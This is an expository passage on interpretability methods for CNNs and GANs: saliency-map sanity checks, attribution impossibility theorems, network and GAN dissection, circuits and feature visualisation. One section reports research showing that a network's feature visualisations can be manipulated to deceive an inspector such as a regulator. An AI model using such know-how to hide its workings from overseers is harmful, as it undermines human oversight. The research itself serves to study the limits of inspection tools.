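"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested heatmap methods in two ways. The first test took Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, and replaced its learned weights with random numbers, block by block from the output down, until none were left after 17 stages. At each stage it compared the new heatmap with the original. The second test shuffled the labels of digit and clothing images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. It then compared their heatmaps with those of networks trained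 on the correct labels. A heatmap that stays the same in either test cannot explain what the network has learned.

Gradient heatmaps and Grad-CAM passed the test because they changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that drops negative values when passing back through each ReLU, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Maps that combined it with Grad-CAM also hardly changed.

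Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of the bird in the test photograph stayed visible after the weights in several blocks were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. But the signs of the scores were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues explain that the method multiplies something like a gradient by the pixel values, so the photograph remains visible whatever the gradient is. For a digit on a black background, the background pixels score zero with any weights. LRP has a similar weakness. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), it still showed the structure of a bird after the weights in several blocks of a VGG network were randomized.

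Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the images used in the sanity checks. If a picture contains a single centred object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, so a correct method would produce similar maps for both. They built tasks where this can't happen. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso alone for the trained network, but both photographs for an untrained one. Guided backpropagation therefore passes on these tasks, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

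Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the check favors noisy maps. The usual measure of similarity between two maps is lowest when the maps are unrelated, so a method that outputs random dots gets an excellent result. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which may be partly why they pass. They also argue that faithful maps should keep some of their structure when the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no change to the upper layers can make that surface affect the classification. In ResNet-34, whose shortcut connections carry signals past individual layers, the scores for the 1,000 categories remained clearly correlated with the original scores after one layer was randomized.

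They then covered image regions in the order each method ranked them and tracked how the prediction changed. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients, which is almost the reverse of the ranking from the sanity checks. They also report later work in which integrated gradients passes the sanity checks once the comparison takes the signs of the attributions into account.

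These replies make a good case against using the checks to rank methods, but they don't refute the basic requirement, which both groups accept. The argument about lower layers can't explain why guided backpropagation's maps stay the same when every layer is random, although Yona and Greenfeld's argument about single objects might. Researchers now tend to use the checks more modestly. For example, *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises the last three layers of VGG-16 as one diagnostic among several and cites the checks' shortcomings.

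### The impossibility theorems

An attribution method can depend on the network and still mislead people about it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studied what a user can infer from an attribution score about the model's behaviour near one input. For example, a user might want to know whether the model's score for a disease would rise if a particular pixel got brighter, or whether the model responds at all to a watermark on the X-ray.

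They treat this as a choice between two hypotheses about the model, which the user makes by looking at the attribution alone. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting its absence, both for the least favourable model. Flipping a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity that add up to 1. Their main theorem is that the sum can never exceed 1 with any complete and linear attribution method. "Linear" here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both complete and linear.

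A model with one pixel as its input shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the pixel's value 0.5. Completeness forces the pixel's score to equal S(0.5) − S(0), however the output varies between those two values. Suppose one model's output rises steadily from 0 to 0.5 as the pixel brightens, while another's climbs to 0.8 at a brightness of 0.3 and then falls back to 0.5. The pixel gets a score of 0.5 in both models, but brightening it further raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The proof builds pairs like this for any two behaviours the user might want to tell apart. It requires the class of possible models to include ones whose output can rise and fall in this way, as the class of reasonably large ReLU networks does.

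Bilodeau and colleagues also looked beyond the worst case, since detours of the damaging kind may be rare in networks trained on photographs. For the very simple family of models ax^n − x, with a drawn at random, they prove that the sign of the score is wrong at least a quarter of the time, given a suitable baseline. They also trained ten CNNs on each of three small image collections and computed attributions for 20 test images per network. They then tested whether the scores could be used to infer the effect of changing single pixels by up to 10% of their range. Integrated gradients and Shapley values performed close to random guessing. So did plain gradients and two other local methods, although these three often did better on tables of data with about ten columns.

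I don't think the image result proves that heatmaps are useless, because a single pixel has very little influence on a photograph's label and people usually look at whole regions.

 The theorem does extend to groups of pixels, however, so looking at regions is no escape from the worst case.

According to the same paper, the gradient is accurate for sufficiently small changes to the pixels, and for larger ones the user can run the model many times on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of testing whether a ten-pixel watermark affects the output, assuming the output can't change faster than the pixels do. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% effect from a 5% change in the pixels more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

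Other theoretical work extends the negative result or offers ways around it. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring features individually can fail even on extremely simple functions with one group of correlated features, while scoring them in groups can succeed. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could be. A gradient is not informative in this sense if the model could be any differentiable function. The paper also derives conditions under which explanations become informative. Prior knowledge helps with the toy network, because someone who knows that it applies one filter, ReLU and max pooling can read the filter, (1, −1), from a single gradient.

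*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* adds a practical defence of attribution. It accepts many of the criticisms, but mostly as guidance for future research, and objects to giving up the methods until someone perfects them. This is reasonable if the user treats a heatmap as a hint about where to run an experiment, but less convincing if the heatmap is the only evidence.

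### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Recent evaluations mostly measure faithfulness by changing the image. In a deletion test, a program removes pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and plots the probability of the label. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion test starts from a blurred or blank image and restores the pixels in the same order, and in this test a larger area is better.

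The results vary a great deal with the images. For a network that recognises hand signs, *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports a deletion area of 0.081 for Grad-CAM and 0.211 for pixels in random order, so Grad-CAM did much better than chance. For a network that recognises plant diseases from leaves, *AgroVisNet* (2026) reports 0.356 for Grad-CAM and 0.225 for random order, so Grad-CAM did worse than chance. It still did slightly better than chance on insertion, at 0.932 against 0.902. *AgroVisNet* explains that the leaf fills most of the frame and the signs of disease are spread across it, so removing one compact region leaves plenty of evidence.

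Tests that remove pixels to check a heatmap can be misleading, because an image with holes in it is unlike anything the network saw in training. The probability may fall because the image looks strange rather than because the evidence is gone. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) notes that common tests of this kind often fail to distinguish real heatmaps from random ones.

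How well a heatmap explains a classification also depends on the network. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to spot AI-made photographs in online product reviews. One detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and none of its heatmaps did measurably better than a random map. On a better detector, 12 of 17 methods beat the random map for edited photographs and 8 did for fully generated ones. Methods that cover parts of the image did best, and no version of Grad-CAM showed an advantage. If a detector barely reacts to the image, there may be nothing for a heatmap to show. Kuturin and colleagues add that beating a random map is not enough to make an explanation faithful.

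*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on one CNN and seven newer networks, most of them vision transformers. A common test counts a success if the brightest point of the heatmap falls within a box around the object. Grad-CAM succeeded on 98% of images with ResNet-50, but a random point succeeds about 60% of the time because the boxes are large and central. A stricter test measures the share of the heatmap's total brightness that lies within the object's exact outline. Grad-CAM scored 0.58, against 0.18 for a random map, but fell to 0.27 on one transformer. No method exceeded 0.60 on any network.

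The ranking of methods on one network correlated only weakly with their ranking on another, averaging 0.35, where 1 would be perfect agreement. These figures concern location, though, and a faithful heatmap should lie partly outside the object if the network relies on the background. The standard correlation measure of faithfulness gave values between −0.07 and 0.09 and could not distinguish the methods. Nishankar and colleagues used one configuration of that measure, so another might do better.

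Together, these results support testing each heatmap method on the network and kind of image being studied, with a random map for comparison, rather than recommending one method for everything.

### Counterfactual images

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap shows only where the evidence is. A bright patch on a bird's head doesn't show whether the network responded to the colour of the feathers, the shape of the beak or the absence of a crest. A counterfactual image is a copy of the picture with the smallest change that would make the classifier change its label. The viewer compares it with the original to see what changed.

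Formally, the program looks for an image x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

L(x′, target label) + λ × d(x, x′)

L is large when the classifier does not give x′ the target label, d measures how far x′ is from the original, and λ sets the balance between them. If the program can change pixels freely, it usually finds a pattern that flips the label but is nearly invisible to people. The solution is to have a generator produce x′, so that it looks like a real picture.

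With a GAN, the program can search for a latent code that reproduces the photograph and then adjust the code until the label changes. According to *FiRe* (2026), diffusion models have since become a major research direction because they produce more realistic edits. *DocVCE* (2025) describes a diffusion method for a classifier of scanned documents. The program adds noise to the original, and the diffusion model removes it step by step. At each step, one gradient pushes the image towards the target label and another keeps it close to the original. A final stage refines the result patch by patch and draws a map of the differences.

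The toy network shows how this can reveal something the gradient misses. Suppose it classifies an image as "edge" when its output is above 0.5. The smallest change to image A that brings the output down to 0.5, measured by the sum of squared changes, gives the pixels 0.75, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.25. All four pixels change because weakening only the first edge would leave the backup edge at 0.6. The gradient at the backup edge is zero until the first edge has weakened. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses classifier gradients to choose which regions to edit and adapts its masks as it edits, which should help in cases like this one.

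The drawback is that the result depends on both the classifier and the generator. For example, a classifier might detect smiles from the mouth alone, while the generator was trained on photographs in which smiling people usually narrow their eyes. When the program pushes the picture towards "smiling", the generator may change both the mouth and the eyes, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that the classifier uses the eyes. A counterfactual can also miss a feature that the classifier does use. If a classifier relies on a hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray and the generator never learned to draw such markers, the counterfactual cannot reveal the problem. Both errors are possible because of how the method works, but these examples don't show how often they occur in practice. A user can check for the first kind of error by pasting the changed regions into the original image one at a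 time and running the classifier on each version.

The connection between the classifier and the diffusion model can also fail. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, point out that existing diffusion methods are fragile because they need classifiers that work reliably on noisy images. Some methods avoid this by estimating the clean image at each step, but according to *FiRe*, errors in the estimate can make the classifier's gradients unstable. Oueslati and colleagues instead build the classifier into the diffusion model and let users switch named concepts on and off. Their edits preserve the correlations between features, which keeps the images plausible but could make it harder to tell which of two correlated features the classifier uses.

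### Why heatmaps don't carry over to generators

Attribution explains a single number, which for a classifier is the label's score. A generator outputs millions of colour values instead. For an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and a latent code of 512 numbers, there are about 1.6 billion derivatives, one for each pair of code number and colour value.

Choosing a single property makes this manageable. For example, someone could use a separate network to measure how much of the picture is door, then explain that measurement. Research on segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of a photograph, already does something similar. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) explains the network's confidence in one region of its output and tests the explanation by deleting the input pixels with the highest scores.

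A segmentation network still takes a photograph as input, but a GAN's generator takes a latent code, a list of numbers that can't be viewed as an image. An attribution method could report that the 37th number contributed most to a door in the generated picture, but no one could look at that number and see why. There is also no obvious baseline. A black image can stand for missing content, but the generator turns a code of all zeros into another complete picture.

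A program could draw a heatmap over a diffusion model's starting noise, which has the shape of an image, but the heatmap would only highlight a patch of random specks. A prompt is easier to read, but it can't explain a door in the picture that isn't in the prompt. To explain the door, researchers have to look inside the generator for units that match something people can name.

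## What single units inside CNNs and GANs respond to and cause

If a unit's feature map is high on trees and low elsewhere across many images, a researcher has some reason to call it a tree unit. The researcher can support this label by measuring how closely the map matches the trees, then switching the unit off and seeing what changes in the output.

Researchers developed most of these methods between 2017 and 2023, on networks that are now old, but work on single units continues.

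### Matching units to concepts

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied a method called network dissection to a VGG-16 that had learned to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as ski resorts, bedrooms and runways. For each unit, the method works like this:

1. Run the network on photographs it did not see in training and record the unit's activation at every position.
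2. Find the threshold that only the highest 1% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of its photograph and keep the region above the threshold.
4. Use a separate segmentation network to mark which pixels belong to each of 1,825 concepts, which include objects, parts of objects, materials and colours.
5. Score the overlap between the unit's region and each concept, and label the unit with the concept that scores highest.

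The score, called intersection over union (IoU), is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one of them. Suppose that in one photograph a unit is active on 40 pixels, a tree covers 50, and 30 pixels belong to both. Together the two regions cover 40 + 50 − 30 = 60 pixels, so the score is 30/60 = 0.5. Identical regions score 1, and regions that don't overlap score 0. The full calculation adds up each count over all the photographs before dividing.

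Real scores are often much lower. Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer matched airplanes best, with a score of only 0.09. The threshold is part of the reason, because it makes a unit's region always cover 1% of all pixels. If a concept covers 10% of them, the score cannot exceed 0.1 even when every active pixel lies on the concept. The segmentation network also makes many mistakes, with an average score of 0.234 on objects.

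Bau and colleagues also tested whether unit 150 could tell airplanes from other objects in ImageNet photographs, which the network had not trained on. They classified each photograph by whether the unit's highest activation passed a single threshold. This was 85.6% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The network had learned to detect airplanes even though its training labels, which included runways and hangars, never included airplanes.

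Together, the 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours. The units two layers earlier matched only 28 kinds of object but slightly more parts, 25.

These counts include every match with a score of at least 0.04, which is a low threshold. A unit with 100 active pixels would match a concept of 100 pixels if they shared only 8. A label from dissection is the best match on a list of concepts, and the unit may also respond to other things, as does the ResNet-50 channel that responds to both clocks and cauliflowers.

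### Switching off units in the classifier

A unit can match snow without having any effect on whether the network recognises a ski resort. To find out which units matter, Bau and colleagues forced each of the 512 units to zero in turn and measured how much worse the network became at telling ski resorts from all other scenes. The four most important units turned out to match snow, mountains, houses and trees. They then removed whole groups of units, without retraining the network:

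| Units left in the last convolutional layer | Ski resort or not (chance 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

When these 20 units are removed, the network can hardly recognise ski resorts but does almost as well as before on scenes in general. If only these 20 are kept, it still recognises ski resorts but almost nothing else. On average over all 365 scenes, removing a scene's 20 most important units lowered accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured the effect of removing them on other images, so a lucky choice of units cannot explain the result.

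This comes much closer to answering "why ski resort?" than a heatmap does, because it uses words such as "snow" and "mountain". But it combines two separate findings, that removing the unit lowers accuracy and that snow is the unit's best match in dissection. If the unit also responds to white walls, some of the lost accuracy could come from losing those responses. Bau and colleagues also found that units important to many scenes match concepts better than units important to one scene or none, so the parts of the computation specific to one scene are harder to name.

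Researchers also used the units to examine an adversarial attack, which changes an image's pixels in a way people cannot see but makes the network give a wrong label. The attack made the network label a ski resort a "bedroom". It lowered the activations of units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and raised those of units for beds, heads and sofas where the photograph showed none. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those that mattered most to the original label and the false one.

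### Why a match is not enough in a generator

A unit in a classifier responds to a photograph that already exists, while a unit in a generator is active before the picture is made. A generator unit that matches trees in the finished pictures may help to draw them, or it may draw something that usually comes with trees, such as the shade underneath. The match is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

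The generator may also be able to produce an object without the unit that matches it. In a GAN that makes pictures of kitchens, Bau and colleagues found a unit whose activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether the picture would contain a large window. Some pictures had large windows even though the unit was inactive, so other units can probably produce windows too.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, had already dealt with this by forcing sets of units on and off. "Off" means zero. "On" means the average activation that the units have where the object appears. A segmentation network then measures how much of the object is in each picture. The average causal effect of a set of units U on a kind of object c is

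δ(U → c) = E[s_c(x_on)] − E[s_c(x_off)]

Here s_c is 1 where the segmentation network finds the object and 0 elsewhere, and E is the average over many latent codes and positions. If trees appear at 30% of the tested positions with the units on and at 5% with the units off, the effect is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. To compare common objects with rare ones, the method divides the effect by the share of positions the object normally covers. If trees normally cover 20% of the positions, the result is 0.25 / 0.20 = 1.25.

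Objects usually depend on several units, and there are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512, which is too many to test. The program instead gives each unit a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly to force it. It uses gradients to adjust the numbers and make the causal effect as large as possible, with a penalty that keeps most of the numbers small. The 20 units with the highest numbers form the set.

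The measurement is accurate only if the segmentation network is. When Bau and colleagues examined an older GAN, the segmentation network mislabeled parts of its distorted bedrooms, and some units got labels such as "sky". They had to filter out the units that produced the least realistic pictures.

### What the units of a GAN draw

*GAN Dissection* studied Progressive GANs, generators that start with a 4-by-4 grid and double its resolution several times. Each was trained on one kind of scene, such as living rooms, conference rooms or churches.

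In the living-room generator, most units that match objects are in the middle layers. The first convolutional layer has almost none, layers 4 to 7 have many, and from layer 10 on the units match materials, edges and colours. In the VGG-16 classifier, the number of matched objects is highest at the end of the convolutional layers. The difference makes sense because a generator has to output pixels rather than a label.

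Switching units off removed some objects quite cleanly. Setting the 20 units that best match trees to zero in a generator of church images reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3%, averaged over 10,000 images. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had been in front of them. In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator had computed the hidden parts of the building before drawing the tree over them. But the experiment doesn't rule out that the later layers simply fill an empty spot next to a wall with more wall.

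Other objects could not be removed completely. In conference rooms, switching off 20 units erased most of the people, curtains or windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or fewer. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has not learned to draw a conference room without chairs, since nearly every one in its training pictures has them. A simpler explanation might be that more than 20 units draw chairs. The living-room generator, for example, has 65 sofa units in one layer, so switching off 20 would leave 45.

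*GAN Dissection* also describes an attempt to add doors to churches by forcing 20 door units on at a single position. On a building, this often produced a door, especially where there was already a window. The new door's size, colour and angle suited the wall around it. In the sky or on a tree, the same change produced no door. The later layers therefore take the surroundings into account. Measurements of those layers showed that the change grew until layer 12 and affected the last layer more near buildings than near trees or sky. The paper does not establish how the later layers suppress a door in the sky.

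Researchers can now partly explain why a door appears in a generated picture: a certain group of units was active at that spot, and the surroundings were suitable for a door. A designer who wants to remove the door can use a painting program built by Bau and colleagues. The user picks "door" or "tree" and draws or erases it with a brush, and the program switches the matching 20 units on or off under the brush.

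### Units that cause visible errors

The clearest practical success of *GAN Dissection* came from units that people didn't need to name. For each of the 512 units in one layer, someone looked at the ten pictures that activated it most and flagged the unit if they had obvious flaws. It took about ten minutes to find 20 such units. Bau and colleagues then switched them off:

| Change to the generator | FID (lower is better) | Judged more realistic than the original |
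|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | – |
| 20 flagged units off | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units off | 43.17 | 49.9% |

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real photographs. Switching off 20 random units did not improve the pictures, so the gain depends on which units are switched off. Bau and colleagues measured this gain on 10,000 pictures selected because they strongly activate the flagged units. The generator's average picture would presumably improve less.

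A program can find some of the units that people flag. When it ranked units by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of the images that activated them most, 10 of the 20 worst-scoring units were among the 20 that people had flagged.

### How many units people can name

Dissection can only label units with concepts from its list, so Bau and colleagues also asked people. For each of the 512 units in layer 4 of the living-room generator, five to nine online workers looked at the image patches that activated it most and described them in one or two words. For 201 units (39%), at least half of the answers were the same word, such as "sofa" or "fireplace".

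Dissection gave 154 of the 201 units a confident label. For 104 of them, the label matched the word people had used, and many of the others were close, such as "curtain" for "window". When other workers rated the labels, most of them accepted 149 of the 154. People found a meaning in the remaining 47 units, but dissection gave them no confident label. One of these units was active on the white bars above and below widescreen pictures, for which the segmentation network had no label.

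The five rejected labels perhaps cast more doubt on the names people gave than on dissection, because a unit's strongest examples can give a wrong idea of what it usually responds to. People called one unit "sofa" after seeing its top 20 pictures, but over 1,000 pictures it was active mostly on ceilings.

### Drawing a picture for a unit

Researchers can also make a new picture that activates a unit as strongly as possible, a method called feature visualisation. The program starts from random noise, then repeatedly computes how each pixel affects the unit's activation and changes the pixels slightly to raise it. *Feature Visualization* (2017) argues that this separates what causes the activation from what only appears alongside the cause. If a unit responds to wheels, photographs that activate it will often show roads too, but the generated picture need not, because adding a road would not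 raise the activation.

On its own, the procedure produces mostly noise, fine patterns that activate the unit but never occur in photographs. The program therefore looks for the image x that maximises

a_u(x) − λ R(x)

where a_u is the unit's activation, R is large for images with a lot of fine noise, and λ sets the balance. It can also shift, rotate or rescale the image a little before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes remain. A generator such as a GAN can keep the image realistic, but then it is hard to tell which details come from the unit and which from the generator.

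One picture may show only one of the things that activate a unit. For example, the four-pixel toy network outputs the largest drop in brightness from one pixel to the next. Starting from image A (0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2), the program brightens the first pixel and darkens the second until the image is 1, 0, 0.8, 0.2 and the output is 1, the highest possible value. The last two pixels keep their starting values because they don't affect the output here, so their gradient is zero. The picture therefore doesn't show that a drop between those two pixels would work equally well.

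A single picture can give a misleading impression of what a unit responds to, so *Feature Visualization* makes several at once and rewards differences between them. For one unit in GoogLeNet, a CNN also called InceptionV1, a single picture suggested the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Some of the varied pictures had no eyes, and they shared the texture of fur. Photographs supported this, including one of a spoon that looked like dog fur. For another unit, the varied pictures showed cats, foxes and cars. The article concludes that single units may not be the right parts to study, although it found them easier to interpret than random combinations of units.

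### Circuits

If the units that feed into a deep unit already have names, an explanation of the deep unit can use those names instead of describing pixels. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) looked for such cases in InceptionV1. They call a group of features and the weights connecting them a circuit.

The main example is a family of units that detect curves. Each unit responds to curves at one angle, and together they cover all angles. The layer before contains simpler curve detectors. The weights from a simple detector to a full one form a 5 by 5 grid. If both detect the same angle, the positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, with small negative weights or zeros around them. If they detect opposite angles, the weights along the curve are negative. The full detector therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve in the right places and subtracts evidence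 for curves that bend the other way. Someone who knows what the simple detectors do can read this directly from the weights.

A larger circuit detects dogs' heads. Over several layers, one group of units responds to heads facing left and another to heads facing right, and each group lowers the other's activations. A later unit adds the activations of both groups and responds to heads facing either way.

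In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues tested one curve unit in more detail. Without seeing the unit's activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves with the wrong angle and images without a curve. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves. But strong activations are rare, so the team also weighted each activation by how often it occurs. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total activation. They attributed the rest to noise and to faint curves that Cammarata missed. This may be right, as heatmaps showed faint curves in many of these images, but the unit could still have a second role.

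Drawings made by a program gave clearer evidence, because simple curves of the right shape raised the unit's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Barely visible changes in angle or curvature could also shift its activation by several standard deviations.

A hard test of an explanation like this is to build the mechanism from scratch. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues set a network's weights by hand, following their account of how curve detection works. The handmade units responded to curves of various sizes and angles much as the learned ones did. A wrong account is unlikely to have produced that match, but the test covered only one small family of units near the start of the network.

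Extending this to a whole network is difficult. After thousands of hours studying single neurons, Olah and colleagues said they had only begun to understand one vision model. Units with several meanings make the work much harder. If two connected units have five meanings each, the weight between them could reflect 25 different relations. In one example of superposition, a unit detects cars from windows above wheels, and the next layer spreads this signal over units that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet, but called their evidence that different networks learn the same features anecdotal.

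Even so, *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) describes the understanding of mechanisms in convolutional image models as relatively detailed, while similar work on language models was only starting. This doesn't fit well with a ranking that puts CNNs last, at least for experts with a lot of time.

### Feature visualisations that show the wrong thing

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualisations show anything. They added a small group of units to InceptionV1. One of them is a classifier that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images produced during feature visualisation, which is easy because the two look so different. The added units pass on the signal of a feather detector when the input is a photograph and that of a doughnut detector when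 it is synthetic. The resulting unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues manipulated the visualisations of every unit in a network's last layer, and could even make them show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second method, which needs no classifier, they gave all 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 nearly the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy. A regulator who uses such visualisations to inspect a company's model could therefore be deceived, though Geirhos and colleagues don't claim to know whether this will ever be a realistic danger.

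They also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. If the visualisation for "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for a visualisation were about as similar to those for photographs of unrelated categories as to those for photographs of its own category. Similarity to its own category rose only in the last third.

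Their third argument is mathematical. A feature visualisation shows where a function reaches its highest value, but gives little information about its values elsewhere. For example, the toy network outputs the largest drop in brightness, and a second network could output that drop raised to the sixth power. Both would reach their maximum of 1 and their minimum of 0 on the same images, but for image A the first outputs 0.8 and the second 0.26. Geirhos and colleagues prove that neural networks in general have this problem. Even if a user knows which images give the highest and lowest activation, there is always another network with the same two images for which the user's predictions fail. The only exceptions are very simple functions, such as a straight line with a single input.

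How much this weakens the case for a unit's name depends on what other evidence supports the name. *Zoom In* had already listed seven kinds of evidence for curve detectors. Feature visualisation is only one of them, and without it the hand-sorted photographs, the drawn curves and the handmade network would all remain. Geirhos and colleagues also tested visualisations of last-layer units, where the correct answer is known because each unit stands for one label, so the result doesn't directly concern curve detectors in earlier layers. A name that rests on a visualisation and a few top photographs is much weaker, and Geirhos and colleagues cite later work in which the top photographs could be manipulated too.

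Both sides give fairly similar practical advice. *Curve Detectors* warns that a unit might behave differently at weaker activations and insists on checking real images. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to find hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always alongside other methods.

### Whether larger models have clearer units

Larger vision models are not necessarily easier to interpret, according to *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023). They might have been, because they have more units and less need to share them between features. The study tested 767 units from nine models with more than 1,900 online participants. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a newer CNN with 89 million, and included vision transformers. Some were trained on about a million images and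 others on 400 million.

Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. They were then shown two new photographs and had to pick the one that activated the unit more. With real photographs as examples, they were right about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. If participants guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in about 60% of the trials.

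Neither larger networks nor more training images made units easier to interpret. Most differences between models were too small to be statistically significant, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues found feature visualisations less helpful than real photographs in every model where they compared the two. A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks had better visualisations than the ordinary version, but photographs were still more useful.

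Even the 80% came from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs were the most extreme in the collection. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment for two of the models with slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of activations. Participants did much worse, and with feature visualisations they were close to guessing. People can learn what activates a unit most, but they often can't predict how it responds to other images, as with the sofa unit that responded mostly to ceilings.

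One objection to the test is that it assumes each unit represents something by itself. If features are spread over several units, single units may stay hard to read while the network as a whole becomes easier to understand. Zimmermann and colleagues accept this possibility, but point out that participants did better than chance, so units can't be entirely the wrong place to look for features. They also allow that better explanation methods might lead to different results.

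The vision transformers in the experiment had no clearer units than the CNNs, so people seem to understand single units in CNNs about as well as those in the newer networks that have replaced CNNs in many uses. The experiment didn't include GANs, diffusion models, or any model that isn't a neural network.

### Research on units since 2025

Researchers still study single units, but recent work often assumes that a unit responds to a mixture of features. Hesse and colleagues in 2025 and Bağcı and colleagues in 2026, for example, split units on this assumption. Shu's single-channel pictures, also from 2026, give less reason to hope that a CNN's units can be named.

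Researchers have also begun to judge such explanations more formally. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists a measure called explanation utility, which is how often people correctly predict a model's behaviour with an explanation, minus how often they do so without it. In Zimmermann and colleagues' easy task, people without examples would presumably be right half the time, so 80% accuracy with examples corresponds to a utility of about 0.3. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would cost about 25,000 dollars, and they published their participants' answers so that others could develop automatic tests.

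Other researchers treat directions, rather than single units, as the basic parts of a network. They look for these directions in a layer's activations, using sparse autoencoders, or in a GAN's latent code, which is the input to its first layer.

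## What the random input of a GAN controls

Once trained, a traditional GAN always produces the same picture from the same latent code. The code, often 512 numbers long, therefore determines every visible detail, including the season and whether a church has a door. But training does not link individual numbers in the code to named properties like these.

### What the generator learns from

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, define training as a contest over a single quantity V:

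min_G max_D V(D, G) = E_x[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real photograph, z is a random code, and G(z) is the picture the generator makes from z. D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a picture is real, and E is an average over many photographs or codes. The program adjusts the discriminator to make V larger, which pushes D towards 1 for photographs and towards 0 for generated pictures. It adjusts the generator to make V smaller, which raises D for generated pictures.

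To adjust one of the generator's weights, the program multiplies three kinds of derivative: how the training objective V changes with the discriminator's output D, how D changes with the pixels, and how the pixels change with the weight. None of these has a separate term for features such as doors or seasons. The generator makes images from the code without receiving any photographs, and only the images are passed to the discriminator. If churches look more real with doors, training makes doors more common, but any mixture of the code's 512 numbers can end up controlling them.

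Developers can give both networks a label as an extra input. BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, takes a category this way. The category has a fixed meaning, but the random numbers supplied with it still do not.

In practice, Goodfellow and colleagues train the generator to raise log D(G(z)) rather than lower log(1 − D(G(z))). Early in training, the generated pictures are so poor that D is close to 0, and log(1 − D) barely changes as they improve. When D is 0.01, log D responds 99 times as strongly to a small rise in the discriminator's raw score, the number it converts into the probability D. The generator still learns only through the discriminator.

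### What the discriminator can tell us

For a fixed generator, Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the best possible discriminator outputs

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

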